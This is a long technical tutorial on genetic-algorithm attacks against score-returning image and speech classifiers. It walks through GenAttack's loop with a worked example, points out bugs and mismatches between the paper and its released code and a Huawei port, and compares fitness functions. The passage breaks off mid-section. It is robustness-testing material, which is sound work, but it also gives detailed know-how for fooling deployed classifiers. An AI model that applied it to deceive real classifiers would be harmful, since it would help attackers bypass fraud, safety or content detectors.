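# Genetic-algorithm attacks on image and speech classifiers that return scores

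## What a genetic attack is and when a tester needs one

A genetic attack searches for inputs that a trained classifier gets wrong. It starts from an input that the classifier handles correctly, such as a photograph or a one-second recording of a spoken word, and makes a handful of copies, each with a little random noise added. It runs the classifier on every copy, recombines the copies that come closest to the wanted mistake, adds fresh noise and repeats. To choose those copies, it uses only the scores that the classifier returns with its answer, usually one probability per class. It does not require the model's weights or any knowledge of how the model works.

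Testers borrow the method from attackers because ordinary testing misses rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A search guided towards failures is far more likely to find one. Real attackers often seem to use cruder tools. NIST, the US standards institute, describes one case in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025). Among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without running an optimizer. A genetic attack is therefore useful mainly for measuring robustness, and is a poor guide to what a fraudster will try.

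### Adversarial examples and the limit on the change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. Let x be the original input, x′ the changed input, D a measure of the distance between them and ε the limit. Then x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. Without the limit, a tester could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and claim success.

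The two most common measures of distance are L∞ ("L-infinity") and L2. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, and the perturbation bound ε usually refers to it. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change can be small by one measure and large by the other. For example, a colour image 299 pixels square, with three colour values per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, contains 268,203 numbers. Shifting every number by 0.05 adds a faint grain, with an L∞ distance of 0.05 and an L2 distance of about 25.9. Shifting a single number from 0 to 1 adds a dot, with a distance of 1 on both measures. The dot is therefore 20 times as large a change as the grain under L∞, but only about 1/26 as large under L2. L∞ suits a genetic attack because it is easy to enforce by clipping every value to within ε of the original after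 each random change.

Published results can be hard to compare because papers use different units. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports L∞ on the 0-to-1 scale, where 0.031 means 8 steps out of 256, but normalizes L2 by the number of pixels. Its L2 bound of 0.005 therefore can't be compared directly with a raw figure like the 25.9 above.

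The size of ε can matter more than the choice of search method, so a success rate means little without it. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, ran several evolutionary and related optimizers against a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Each optimizer had a population of 500 candidates and up to 500 rounds. Practically all of them failed at an ε of 0.01, while at 0.1 and 0.2 most of them changed the classifier's label for the majority of images.

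These limits are also a weak model of real threats, since an attacker who puts stickers on a road sign can change pixels by more than 0.05. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the limits on the grounds that a model that fails within a small bound will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. They acknowledge that a model may still fail outside the bound even if it holds up within it.

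The tester also has to specify which mistakes count as success. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for one chosen in advance. Targeted attacks can be much harder. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) tried to push each CIFAR-10 image into each of the nine other classes by altering one pixel. On one of their networks, 68.71% of images reached at least one wrong class, but the average image reached only 1.9 of the nine, a targeted success rate of roughly a fifth. Untargeted success can be trivial on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Athalye and colleagues point out that confusing a German shepherd with a Doberman may mean little, and they consider targeted attacks better evidence of an attack's strength. A defender, however, makes the stronger claim by showing resistance to untargeted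 attacks.

### Three levels of access

The attacks a tester can run depend on what the model returns. With full (white-box) access, the tester has the weights and can compute the gradient, which gives how fast the wanted score changes as each pixel or audio sample changes. Projected gradient descent, a standard white-box attack, repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction the gradient indicates and brings the result back inside ε. If part of the model has no usable gradient, the tester can replace it with a smooth stand-in for that part of the calculation.

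With score access, the tester submits an input and receives only probabilities or logits, the raw numbers from which the model computes probabilities. The tester can estimate the gradient from how the scores respond to small changes in the input, or can try changes and keep the ones that help. Genetic attacks do the latter. Any attack that relies on this access is called a score-based attack, and each evaluation of the model on one input is called a query.

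With label-only access, the tester sees only the winning class or, for speech, the transcript. Most small changes leave the label the same, so the tester can't tell whether they helped. The Boundary Attack, the first of this kind, starts from an input altered so heavily that the model already gets it wrong, then moves along the border between right and wrong answers, getting closer to the original. This takes many queries, often up to tens of thousands of very similar ones according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026), though NIST, writing about query attacks in general, cites recent techniques that typically need fewer than 1,000. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, judge that score-based attacks usually need fewer queries and succeed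 more often than label-only ones.

It is less clear how often an outsider can get scores. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) treats label-only access as the most practical case because many real applications return only a label. Javeri and colleagues consider deployed classifiers that must return confidence scores. Someone testing their own organization's model can read the scores from their own copy, but an outside auditor can run a standard genetic attack only if the classifier returns them.

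### How a genetic algorithm searches

A genetic algorithm improves a set of candidate solutions by imitating breeding. Suppose a cook wants a better biscuit and has a taster who gives marks out of ten but never explains them. Each recipe is three numbers: grams of sugar, minutes in the oven, pinches of salt. Recipe A (80, 12, 1) earns 7 marks, recipe B (120, 9, 2) earns 6, and recipe C (200, 20, 0) earns 2.

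- **Selection.** The cook draws two parents at random, with odds that favour high marks. A and B will probably breed and C probably won't.
- **Crossover.** The child takes each number from one parent or the other: sugar from A, baking time from B, salt from A. That gives (80, 9, 1).
- **Mutation.** The cook changes an occasional number at random, say 9 minutes to 10, so that the next batch can contain something neither parent had.

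The cook also bakes A again unchanged, so the best mark in the next batch will be at least 7, as long as the taster always gives the same biscuit the same mark.

In a genetic attack, each candidate is an image or recording made of thousands of numbers, and the classifier scores it. The set of candidates held at one time is the population, and one round of scoring and breeding is a generation. The tester computes each candidate's fitness from the classifier's scores. In a targeted attack, fitness typically rises with the probability of the target class. The elite is the candidate that passes into the next generation unchanged. The mutation probability ρ sets how often a value changes, and the mutation range α sets how far it can move, as a fraction of the maximum allowed change ε. Scoring a candidate takes one query, so a larger population uses more queries per generation.

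The scorer in this loop can be a person rather than a formula. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes the website PicBreeder, where visitors determine fitness by picking the pictures they like, and those pictures become the parents of the next generation.

### Why search without a gradient

A gradient gives information about every pixel at once, which is more than a single fitness score provides, so a tester needs a reason to give up the gradient. The simplest reason is that the tester can only query the model, as with a commercial service.

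The other common reason is that some step between the input and the answer has no useful gradient. For example, a preprocessing step might round every pixel to the nearest multiple of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show the tester which way to change the pixel. Larger random changes do cross the rounding steps and change the scores. Athalye and colleagues give two other causes: randomness at test time, which makes each gradient a noisy sample, and very long chains of computation, in which gradients shrink to almost zero or become extremely large. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) chose a genetic algorithm for the speech attack in *Did you hear that?* because they considered the standard audio front end, which turns sound into compact frequency features, not differentiable.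 That claim was too strong, since the Fourier transform, logarithm and weighted sums in such a front end do have derivatives.

Testers who hold a model's weights may also need a gradient-free attack, such as a genetic one. Some defences cause gradient masking, meaning they make gradients absent, noisy or misleading without removing the adversarial examples. A gradient attack then fails even though the model is still vulnerable. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, found that seven depended on gradient masking, and broke six of those completely and one in part. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise evaluators with full access to run at least one gradient-free attack and one label-only attack as well as gradient attacks. Gradient-free attacks should almost always do worse than gradient attacks, so if they do better, that is strong evidence of gradient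 masking.

Writers on evolutionary methods also argue that a population is less likely to get stuck at a local optimum, a point that no small change improves. Zarzecki and Arabas show that such points exist. They ran a purely local search on the same images from many random seeds, and it ended at different perturbations of differing quality. But a tester working within a fixed ε needs only one perturbation that succeeds, and one is easier to find when many exist. The argument is stronger for someone who wants the smallest possible perturbation.

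A tester with scores could still try to rebuild the gradient, and the obvious method shows why people looked for alternatives. To find the slope for one pixel value, raise it by a small amount h and query the model, lower it by h and query again, then divide the difference between the two scores by 2h. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, did the sum for Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes 299×299 colour images:

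299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, and 268,203 × 2 = 536,406 queries

Estimating one full gradient, enough for one step of the attack, takes about 536,000 queries, or about three hours at 20 milliseconds a query. A targeted attack can need hundreds of steps, and even one hundred would take 53.6 million queries and more than twelve days for a single image.

No serious attack estimates the full gradient one coordinate at a time, so the number of queries that would take is a poor baseline for judging one. ZOO (zeroth-order optimization) updates one value or a small batch at a time and concentrates on the pixels that matter most. Other methods measure the slope along a modest number of random directions through the whole image and average the results. This gives a noisier gradient, but the tester can choose how many queries to use. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports a median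 of 11,081 queries for successful targeted attacks on Inception-v3, compared with 2.6 million for ZOO. That median is about 2% of the queries needed for one full coordinate-wise gradient. GenAttack's advantage over random-direction methods was far smaller.

### Where the method came from

Evolved images came before evolved adversarial examples. In a 2015 conference paper, Nguyen and colleagues bred pictures using a network's own class score as the fitness, producing patterns that people could not recognize but that a digit classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. These "fooling" images did not have to resemble an original. The search was less effective at larger scale, reaching a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations when it mutated raw pixels against an ImageNet model. In 2017 Su and colleagues applied evolutionary search to real photographs in their one-pixel attack.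 They used differential evolution, a relative of the genetic algorithm that builds each child from three randomly drawn candidates and keeps it only if it beats its own parent. Their version used a population of 400 and no crossover, and limited how many pixels could change but not by how much. The speech-command attack by Alzantot and colleagues appeared at a NIPS workshop the same year. GenAttack, which has the same lead author, followed in 2018 and appeared at the evolutionary-computation conference GECCO in 2019. In *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the later work towards larger search spaces and scarcer feedback, including attacks that use only labels.

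### The decisions a tester has to make, in order

1. **Fix the threat model.** Write down the access level, the goal (targeted or untargeted), the distance measure, ε and its units. Attack only inputs that the model classifies correctly to begin with, or its ordinary errors will inflate the success rate.
2. **Decide what the genetic attack is for.** A tester who holds the weights should run a gradient attack first and use the genetic one as a check on it, comparing the two input by input, because averages can hide the cases where only the gradient-free attack succeeds.
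3. **Choose the fitness.** It can reward the target's probability alone or the target's lead over other classes, and it can subtract a penalty for large perturbations.
4. **Set the query budget, then divide it.** With 100,000 queries, a population of six gets about 16,700 generations and a population of 500 gets 200. Mutation, crossover and the number of values to search over come after that.
5. **For speech, define a hit.** Forcing one command label out of ten is a different task from forcing a whole sentence.
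6. **Attack the whole pipeline.** Include any compression, filtering or random noise that the deployed system applies. If the same input can return different scores, decide how many queries to average for each candidate and how many repeated hits make a success.
7. **Decide beforehand how to read a failure.** Carlini and colleagues suggest checks that carry over directly: success should rise as ε grows and reach 100% once ε is large enough, and doubling the number of iterations should add no new successes. If a check fails, the attack was too weak to show anything about the model.
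8. **Pick the competing attacks.** Run them on the same inputs, with the same ε and the same query budget.

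## Running the attack on an image classifier, step by step

Alzantot and colleagues published pseudocode and working code for GenAttack, and the two differ in ways that affect reimplementations. The attack is targeted. Its inputs are the original image x, the target class t, the perturbation bound ε (δmax in the paper), the population size N, the mutation probability ρ, the mutation range α and a selection temperature τ.

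### The loop, line by line

1. Create the population. Add random noise, drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε, to every value of x, and do this N times. This uses no queries. If the tester starts from N unaltered copies instead, they all get the same score and crossover has nothing to combine.

2. Score every candidate. Only this step uses queries, N of them in the first generation. The fitness F is the log of the target's probability minus the log of the combined probability of all the other classes. Since the probabilities add up to 1, F = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the target's probability. F is 0 when p is 50%, about −2.2 at 10% and about −6.9 at 0.1%.

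3. Check for success. If the classifier's top class for the fittest candidate is t, return that candidate and stop. This reuses the scores from step 2. Without the check, the attack keeps spending queries after it has succeeded. The pseudocode checks only the fittest candidate, which can miss a hit. Suppose one candidate gets 40% for the target and 45% for the original class, while another gets 36% for the target and 33% and 31% for the other two. The first is fitter, but only the second fools the classifier. The released code checks all N.

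4. Copy the elite into the next generation. If the tester saves its score, each later generation costs N − 1 queries instead of N. Without the copy, every child could turn out worse than the best parent, and the search would lose ground.

5. Turn fitness into selection probabilities with a softmax: candidate i gets e^(Fᵢ/τ), divided by the sum of that quantity over the population. A low τ concentrates the choice on the fittest candidates, and a high τ makes it nearly even. If the tester ignores fitness and draws parents evenly, copying the elite is all that keeps the search moving in the right direction.

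6. Cross over. For each of the N − 1 children, draw two parents independently (both can be the same candidate) and take each pixel value from one or the other by tossing a biased coin. No queries. Without crossover, the attack can't combine useful changes from two candidates.

7. Mutate. With probability ρ, add noise between −αε and +αε to each value of the child. No queries here either. Without mutation, the search can only reshuffle the N starting values of each pixel, and a value that drops out of the population never comes back.

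8. Clip. Move any value that is more than ε from the original back to the edge of the bound. This is free as well. Without it, mutations add up over hundreds of generations and the attack can succeed with a larger perturbation than the tester reports. A second clip should keep pixels within the valid range, since noise can make a black pixel negative. The pseudocode has only the first clip, while the released code applies both.

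The loop then returns to step 2. For ImageNet, two additions speed up the attack. It reduces ρ and α when progress stalls, and it searches over a small noise image that it enlarges to full size before scoring.

### One generation by hand

Take an image of four grey pixels and a classifier that knows two classes, cat and dog. The image is a cat and the target is dog. Let ε = 0.10, ρ = 0.25, α = 0.5 and τ = 1. To keep the invented scores consistent, suppose the classifier follows this formula, where d₁ to d₄ are the changes to the four pixels:

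F = −2 + 10d₁ − 10d₂ + 5d₃ + 5d₄

The tester doesn't know the formula and sees only the probabilities. The classifier gives the unaltered image a 12% probability of being a dog. The six starting candidates score as follows, with changes given in hundredths.

| Candidate | Changes to pixels 1–4 | Probability of dog | F | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6, −4, +2, −2 | 26.9% | −1.0 | 26.4% |
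| 2 | +3, −7, −4, +8 | 31.0% | −0.8 | 32.2% |
| 3 | −5, +2, +9, +1 | 10.0% | −2.2 | 7.9% |
| 4 | +8, +3, −6, +4 | 16.8% | −1.6 | 14.5% |
| 5 | −9, +6, −2, −8 | 1.8% | −4.0 | 1.3% |
| 6 | −1, −8, +5, −7 | 19.8% | −1.4 | 17.7% |

That took six queries. No candidate has reached 50%, so the attack continues. Candidate 2, the elite, passes to the next generation unchanged. The attack then draws parents five times, producing one child each time.

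| Child | Parents | After crossover | Mutation | After clipping | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 1 | +6, −7, +2, +8 | pixel 4: +4 | +6, −7, +2, +10 | −0.10 |
| B | 2 and 6 | +3, −8, −4, +8 | none | +3, −8, −4, +8 | −0.70 |
| C | 1 and 4 | +8, −4, +2, −2 | pixel 3: −3 | +8, −4, −1, −2 | −0.95 |
| D | 2 and 2 | +3, −7, −4, +8 | pixel 1: −4 | −1, −7, −4, +8 | −1.20 |
| E | 6 and 3 | −1, −8, +9, −7 | pixel 4: +3 | −1, −8, +9, −4 | −1.05 |

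Each pixel of child A comes from candidate 2 with probability 32.2 / (32.2 + 26.4), or 55%, and otherwise from candidate 1. Here, candidate 2 supplies pixels 2 and 4, and candidate 1 supplies pixels 1 and 3. Mutation then raises pixel 4 from +8 to +12, which is outside the bound, so clipping brings it back to +10. The classifier gives child A 47.5% for dog, well above either parent's score. Child D has the elite as both parents but scores lower than the elite, because its one mutation changed a pixel in the wrong direction.

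Scoring the children takes five more queries, for a total of 11. Child A is the new elite. If a single mutation happened to raise its first pixel by another 0.03, the attack would succeed, with F at +0.2 and the probability of dog at 55%.

Selection depends heavily on the temperature. At τ = 0.1, candidate 2 would have an 88% chance of selection, candidate 1 would have a 12% chance, and the other four together would have about 0.25%. About 77% of children would have candidate 2 as both parents, so crossover would have little effect.

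### The printed crossover rule favours the worse parent

The worked example uses the crossover rule from the released code. In the paper, Alzantot and colleagues print a different one, in which the first parent supplies each value with probability

p = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

The crossover probability p = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂) favors the worse parent when both fitness values are negative, and the attack's fitness is negative whenever the target's probability is below 50%. If F₁ = −2 and F₂ = −8, then p = −2 / −10 = 0.2, so the better parent supplies only 20% of the values. The formula would be sensible for a fitness that is always positive, such as the target's probability itself.

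The problem lasts for the whole search because parents that reach the crossover step never have positive fitness. Positive fitness means the target has more than half of the probability, so it is the top class and the attack has already stopped. Whenever the parents' fitness differs, the printed rule therefore favours the worse one.

When F₁ and F₂ have opposite signs, the formula doesn't give a valid probability. For example, F₁ = 1 and F₂ = −0.5 give p = 2, and values that sum to zero cause a division by zero. The basic attack stops before this can happen, but a variant that continues after the classifier first returns the target label may not. One such variant is the paper's attack on a randomized defence, which counts a candidate as successful only if the classifier returns the target label three times in a row.

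In their released code, Alzantot and colleagues use the parents' selection probabilities, P₁ and P₂, instead of raw fitness:

p = P₁ / (P₁ + P₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(F₁ − F₂)/τ))

This always lies between 0 and 1 and favours the better parent. For fitness values of −2 and −8, the better parent supplies 99.8% of the values at τ = 1, and practically all of them at lower temperatures. The same rule appears in Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.genetic_attack* (2019), a port of GenAttack for the company's robustness-testing library. The code's rule is the better choice for a new implementation because it is presumably the one used for the published results.

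An attack using the printed formula would probably still work, but more slowly. At a low temperature, selection mostly pairs parents of similar fitness, and the printed rule draws almost equally from both. With fitness values of −2.0 and −2.1, 49% of the child comes from the better parent, compared with 73% under the code's rule at τ = 0.1.

### Published settings and the repository's commands

The paper reports tests on 1,000 images from MNIST (28×28-pixel handwritten digits), 1,000 from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet. The classifier had labelled every image correctly before the attack, and each image got a random target class. Alzantot's README for the code gives example commands for the same three datasets, but several settings differ from the paper's.

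| Run | N | ρ | α | ε | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, paper | 6 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 100,000 queries |
| MNIST, README | 4 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 10,000 generations (about 30,000 queries) |
| CIFAR-10, paper | 6 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 100,000 queries |
| CIFAR-10, README | 4 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 10,000 generations (about 30,000 queries) |
| ImageNet, paper | 6 | 0.5, falling to 0.1 | 0.4, falling to 0.15 | 0.05 | 1,000,000 queries |
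| ImageNet with speed-ups, README | 6 | 0.5, falling to 0.1 | 0.4, falling to 0.15 | 0.05 | 100,000 generations (about 500,000 queries) |
| ImageNet without speed-ups, README | 6 | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 500,000 generations (about 2.5 million queries) |

An MNIST image has 784 values, so mutation changes about 39 of them per child with the paper's ρ and about 235 with the README's. For CIFAR-10, both settings change about 154 of 3,072 values, but a single mutation can move a value by the full 0.05 in the paper and by only 0.0125 in the README. Someone who runs the README commands and gets a different median query count from the paper's hasn't necessarily failed to reproduce its results.

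The paper lists τ as an input without giving its value. In the code, τ defaults to 0.1 for command-line runs and 0.3 for direct calls to the attack class. The command-line options for ρ and α change meaning in adaptive mode, where they set the parameters' minimum values. That is why the README's ImageNet command, which passes 0.10 and 0.15, matches the paper.

The query limit needs converting too, because the code's `max_steps` option caps generations. To stay within 100,000 queries with six candidates, a tester should set it to just under 20,000 if the elite's score is saved, or about 16,700 if the model scores all six every generation. The released code scores all six but reports the lower count, (N − 1) × generations + 1. For the README's two sample runs, which get a squirrel classified as a parking meter, it reports 74,171 queries without the speed-ups and 11,696 with them. By that formula,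 the runs took 14,834 and 2,339 generations, so the model actually evaluated 89,004 and 14,034 images. The reported counts are fair for a deterministic model, since a tester could have saved the elite's score, but they are too low for a service that bills for every image, unless the tester changes the code to save that score.

Later papers that use GenAttack sometimes report only the number of generations, which makes their budgets hard to judge. *BreakingBED* (Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues, 2021) uses GenAttack to compare ordinary image classifiers with compressed ones. After 200 generations against ImageNet models, with ε = 8 (apparently on the 0-to-255 scale), the attack had forced the target label on 14.52% of images for an ordinary ResNet18 and 0.64% for a version with weights and activations reduced to ±1. The researchers conclude that such binary networks are more resilient.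 But their longest ImageNet runs had 1,000 generations of six candidates, or about 5,000 queries, which is less than half of GenAttack's median for successful attacks on Inception-v3, so binary networks may just take longer to attack.

### Faults in the two implementations

The code from Alzantot and colleagues creates the starting noise with its mutation function, which changes only a fraction ρ of the image's values. With the README's settings for ImageNet without speed-ups, that is about 1,340 of 268,203 values, so the first candidates are almost identical. In adaptive mode the effect soon disappears, because every value mutates during the first ten generations.

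The code also clips the image it sends to the classifier but not the noise it stores. The scored images stay within ε of the original, but a stored change can grow well beyond ε. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the stored change to a pixel has reached +0.09. A mutation of −0.02 brings it to +0.07, which is still clipped to +0.05, so the image and its score stay the same. Clipping the stored noise as well, as in the pseudocode, avoids this.

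The command-line program has some faults. It adds 1 to the target class number the user supplies. This is right for the ImageNet model, which has an extra class at position 0, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 a request for class 3 makes the attack target class 4. A request for class 0 gives a random target because the program treats 0 as "not set". The README's CIFAR-10 command stops with an error because it uses the model name `cifar10`, while the program accepts only `cifar`. Despite its name, `genattack_tf2.py` needs version 1 of TensorFlow, the machine-learning library.

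Huawei's port has a more serious fault. It clips mutated children to the valid pixel range but never back to ε. A value at the default bound of 0.15 can move to 0.18 with one mutation, and the program will still report a success. Success rates from this version therefore need a separate check of the perturbation size.

Other faults in the port make the search weaker or less predictable:

- The starting noise is never negative, so no pixel in the first generation is darker than the original. With the default settings, about a quarter of the values start exactly at the upper bound.
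- Mutations should be spread evenly over their range, but with the defaults 94% of them are exactly +0.03 or −0.03.
- The fitness is a plain difference between probabilities instead of a log ratio. When the target's probability doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, a candidate's odds of selection rise by less than 1% at τ = 0.3. With the log ratio, they rise about tenfold.
- The program doesn't reset its record of progress between images. In adaptive mode, a later image can therefore start with mutation settings that have already shrunk during the attack on an earlier one.

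The default limit of 1,000 generations is also low. With six candidates per generation, it allows 6,000 queries per image, compared with 100,000 or 1,000,000 in the paper.

### Signs of a faulty run

Most of these faults show up in a log that records, for each generation, the best fitness, the spread of fitness across the population and the largest change to any pixel.

- **The elite's fitness falls.** With a deterministic model this can't happen if the elite really passes on unchanged. Either the program mutates the elite along with the children, or the same image gets different scores on different runs. Score one image twice to find out. A common cause is batch normalization, a layer that rescales a network's internal values. Left in training mode, it makes each candidate's score depend on the other images in the batch. Vemparala and colleagues avoided this by using the fixed statistics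 from training.

- **The population consists of near-copies.** Some similarity is normal, because a strong elite has many children. But two mutated copies of the same parent should still differ in roughly 2ρ of their values when ρ is small. If they differ in far fewer, mutation isn't working properly. If every child has the elite as both parents for generation after generation, τ is probably too low.

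- **All the fitness values are identical.** The service may be rounding its scores, so that a target probability of 0.00001 comes back as 0. The released GenAttack code adds a tiny constant before taking the logarithm, which prevents a crash but gives all such candidates a fitness of about −69. The search then wanders at random until some candidate gets a score above zero.

- **The perturbation is outside the bound after resizing.** Bilinear enlargement, which GenAttack uses, only averages neighbouring noise values, so it can't exceed their range. Bicubic enlargement can overshoot. The safe order is to enlarge the noise, add it to the image and then clip.

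- **The perturbation is outside the bound after saving.** An ε of 0.05 is 12.75 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and rounding can turn that into 13 steps, or 0.051. JPEG compression changes the pixels further. The GenAttack code saves its results as JPEG files through an old SciPy function that also stretches the image's contrast to the full range, so those files aren't the images that fooled the classifier. The distances in its results table are still valid, because the program computes them from the arrays in memory and not from the saved files. Testers should store the raw array or a lossless 8-bit file, then reload it and measure and score it again.

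- **A success disappears when the tester scores the image again.** Foolbox's *FAQ*, written for users of an open-source attack library, gives two likely causes. The attack and the final check may preprocess the image differently, or the model may be random.

- **Some successes have a perturbation of zero.** The model had already misclassified those inputs. Foolbox returns such an input as an adversarial example at distance 0 without running the attack, so the tester has to remove it from the count. The GenAttack program skips these images and leaves them out of the total.

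## Choosing what the fitness rewards

GenAttack's fitness F is the log of the target class's probability f_t minus the log of the other classes' combined probability, which equals log(f_t / (1 − f_t)). F depends only on f_t and rises with it, so ranking a population by either measure gives the same order and the same elite. The two measures differ only in how far apart they place the candidates, which matters because GenAttack chooses parents with a softmax over fitness. Alzantot and colleagues say the logarithms help to avoid numerical problems. They call f_t alone a reasonable choice, but found it more efficient to push the other classes down as well. That explanation can't be right as it stands, because raising f_t lowers the other classes' total by the same amount under either measure.

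### Spacing and temperature

When the fitness F is the log ratio, a candidate's softmax weight, e^(F/τ), is the target's odds, f_t / (1 − f_t), raised to the power 1/τ. A candidate's chance of selection is therefore proportional to those odds at τ = 1 and to their tenth power at τ = 0.1.

Suppose one candidate gives the target a probability of 0.0001 and another gives it 0.0002. The better candidate's advantage in selection is as follows.

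| Fitness | τ = 1 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target probability | 1.0001 to 1 | 1.0003 to 1 | 1.001 to 1 |
| Log ratio | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 | about 1,000 to 1 |

With raw probabilities as the fitness, the attack picks candidates at 0.0001 and 0.0002 almost equally often, even though the second is twice as good. A much lower temperature doesn't solve this. Favouring the second candidate by 2 to 1 would require a τ of about 0.00014. Later in the search, that temperature would favour a candidate at 21% over one at 20% by 2^100 to 1, and every child would have the elite as both parents. The log ratio works throughout the early search because it responds to relative gains. At τ = 0.1, a 10% improvement multiplies a candidate's odds of selection by about 2.6, whether the probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.00011 or from 1% to 1.1%.

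Whether 1,000 to 1 is too greedy depends on how much the candidates in a generation differ. If the best is only 5% better than the next, τ = 0.1 gives it an advantage of 1.6 to 1. A tester can check a run by dividing the gap in F between the best and median candidates by τ. If the result is 1, the attack picks the best candidate 2.7 times as often as the median one, and if it is 7, about 1,100 times as often.

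The fitness in Huawei's port is the plain difference between probabilities, which equals 2f_t − 1. It therefore still selects the right candidate as the elite, but it separates candidates' scores as weakly as raw probabilities do.

### Subtracting only the largest rival

For a randomized defence, where they average the fitness over repeated queries, Alzantot and colleagues subtract only the strongest competing class:

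M = log f_t − log max f_c, where f_c is the probability of class c and the maximum is over every class except the target

This is a margin, and it can rank candidates differently from the log ratio. In the earlier example of a hit that GenAttack's success check can miss, one candidate has 40% for the target and 45% for the original class, while the other fools the classifier with 36% for the target and 33% for its closest rival. The first has the higher log ratio (−0.41 against −0.58), but the second has the higher margin (+0.09 against −0.12). A margin is positive exactly when the target is the top class, so a program that ranks candidates by margin can check only the fittest one without missing a hit.

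The margin can also reward changes that don't raise the target's probability. Suppose the search starts with 1% for the target and 90% for the original class. One candidate doubles the target to 2% and leaves the original at 90%. Another leaves the target at 1% but cuts the original to 40%, with the rest spread thinly over hundreds of classes. The second candidate has the higher margin, −3.7 compared with −3.8.

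This seems to require more queries in practice. *Square Attack* (2019), a random search that changes square patches of an image, reports that the margin was less query-efficient in targeted attacks than cross-entropy on the target class. The suggested explanation is that the largest rival keeps changing, so the changes to the image tend to cancel out. Cross-entropy on the target is −log f_t, so minimizing it ranks candidates exactly as GenAttack's log ratio does. The result therefore supports the log ratio for targeted attacks, although Square Attack improves a single candidate and has no population.

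In an untargeted attack, a fitness that rewards a low true-class probability instead of a margin can miss a success. It ranks a candidate with 40% for the true class and 30% for each of two others above one with 45% for the true class, 50% for a wrong class and 5% for another, even though only the second is an adversarial example. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a three-class problem in which even a perfect search fails for this reason. The perturbation that maximizes cross-entropy leaves the classification correct, while maximizing the margin against each wrong class separately finds an adversarial example. The construction proves that this failure is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

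*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) uses a margin for untargeted attacks and cross-entropy for targeted ones, with 50 candidates. The margin is the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the true class's logit, so a positive value means success. The paper prints the success condition with the sign reversed, so a program that followed it would stop on images that the model still classifies correctly.

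GenAttack's released code, in its adaptive mode, can treat a search as stalled while the fitness is still rising. Alzantot and colleagues select candidates for breeding by the log ratio, but their program detects stalls using a margin in plain probabilities, the target's minus the top class's. If the target's probability rises from one in a billion to ten in a billion, the fitness rises by 2.3, but a margin close to −1 can stay the same in single-precision arithmetic. After about 300 generations without recorded progress, the program makes mutations smaller and rarer. Using the elite's fitness for the stall test, as the paper describes, avoids the problem.

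The best fitness also depends on how many inputs the attack must get misclassified. *EvA* (2025) describes a genetic attack on models that label the nodes of a graph. The attack searches for one set of changed connections that causes as many wrong labels as possible. Cross-entropy summed over the nodes made poor use of the allowed changes because it kept rewarding further damage to nodes that were already mislabeled. A margin-based fitness did better, and the model's accuracy did best. Accuracy would be useless for attacking a single image, since every candidate would score the same until one succeeded, but it might suit a search for one perturbation that makes a classifier mislabel hundreds of images.

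### Rewarding confusion instead of error

Some fitness functions reward an uncertain classifier rather than a wrong one. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, compared two that do so to different degrees. The simpler one is 1 minus the highest class probability. The other is

2 − (gap between the two highest probabilities) − (probability of the intended label)

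One genetic algorithm searches the inputs of an image generator for pictures that the classifier gets wrong, rather than perturbing an existing image. Each input consists of 100 numbers for MNIST digits and 80 for CIFAR-10 objects. With the simpler of the two fitness functions, 24% of the digits and 58% of the objects generated during the search were misclassified. With the other, 35% of the digits and 75% of the objects were.

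These percentages count every image the search produced, with no perturbation bound, so they differ from the usual success rates. They also depend on the generator having drawn what it was asked to. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that a person would recognize every image correctly, but the second fitness alone produced about 3.5 million successful images, too many to check by eye.

The comparison is still informative because the generator, classifier and search stayed the same. The simpler fitness function gives almost no credit for a confident mistake, so an image with 99% for a wrong label scores 0.01. The second function also penalizes the intended label, and it produced about four times as many airplane images with a wrong label above 90%. However, the simpler function produced more misclassified 6s and 9s.

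Even the better function can rank a failed attack above a successful one. Lower scores are better, but an image with 51% for the intended label and 49% for another scores 1.47, while one with 99% for a wrong label and 1% for the intended one scores 1.01. A margin would rank the two correctly.

### Penalizing the size of the perturbation

A fitness can also favour small changes:
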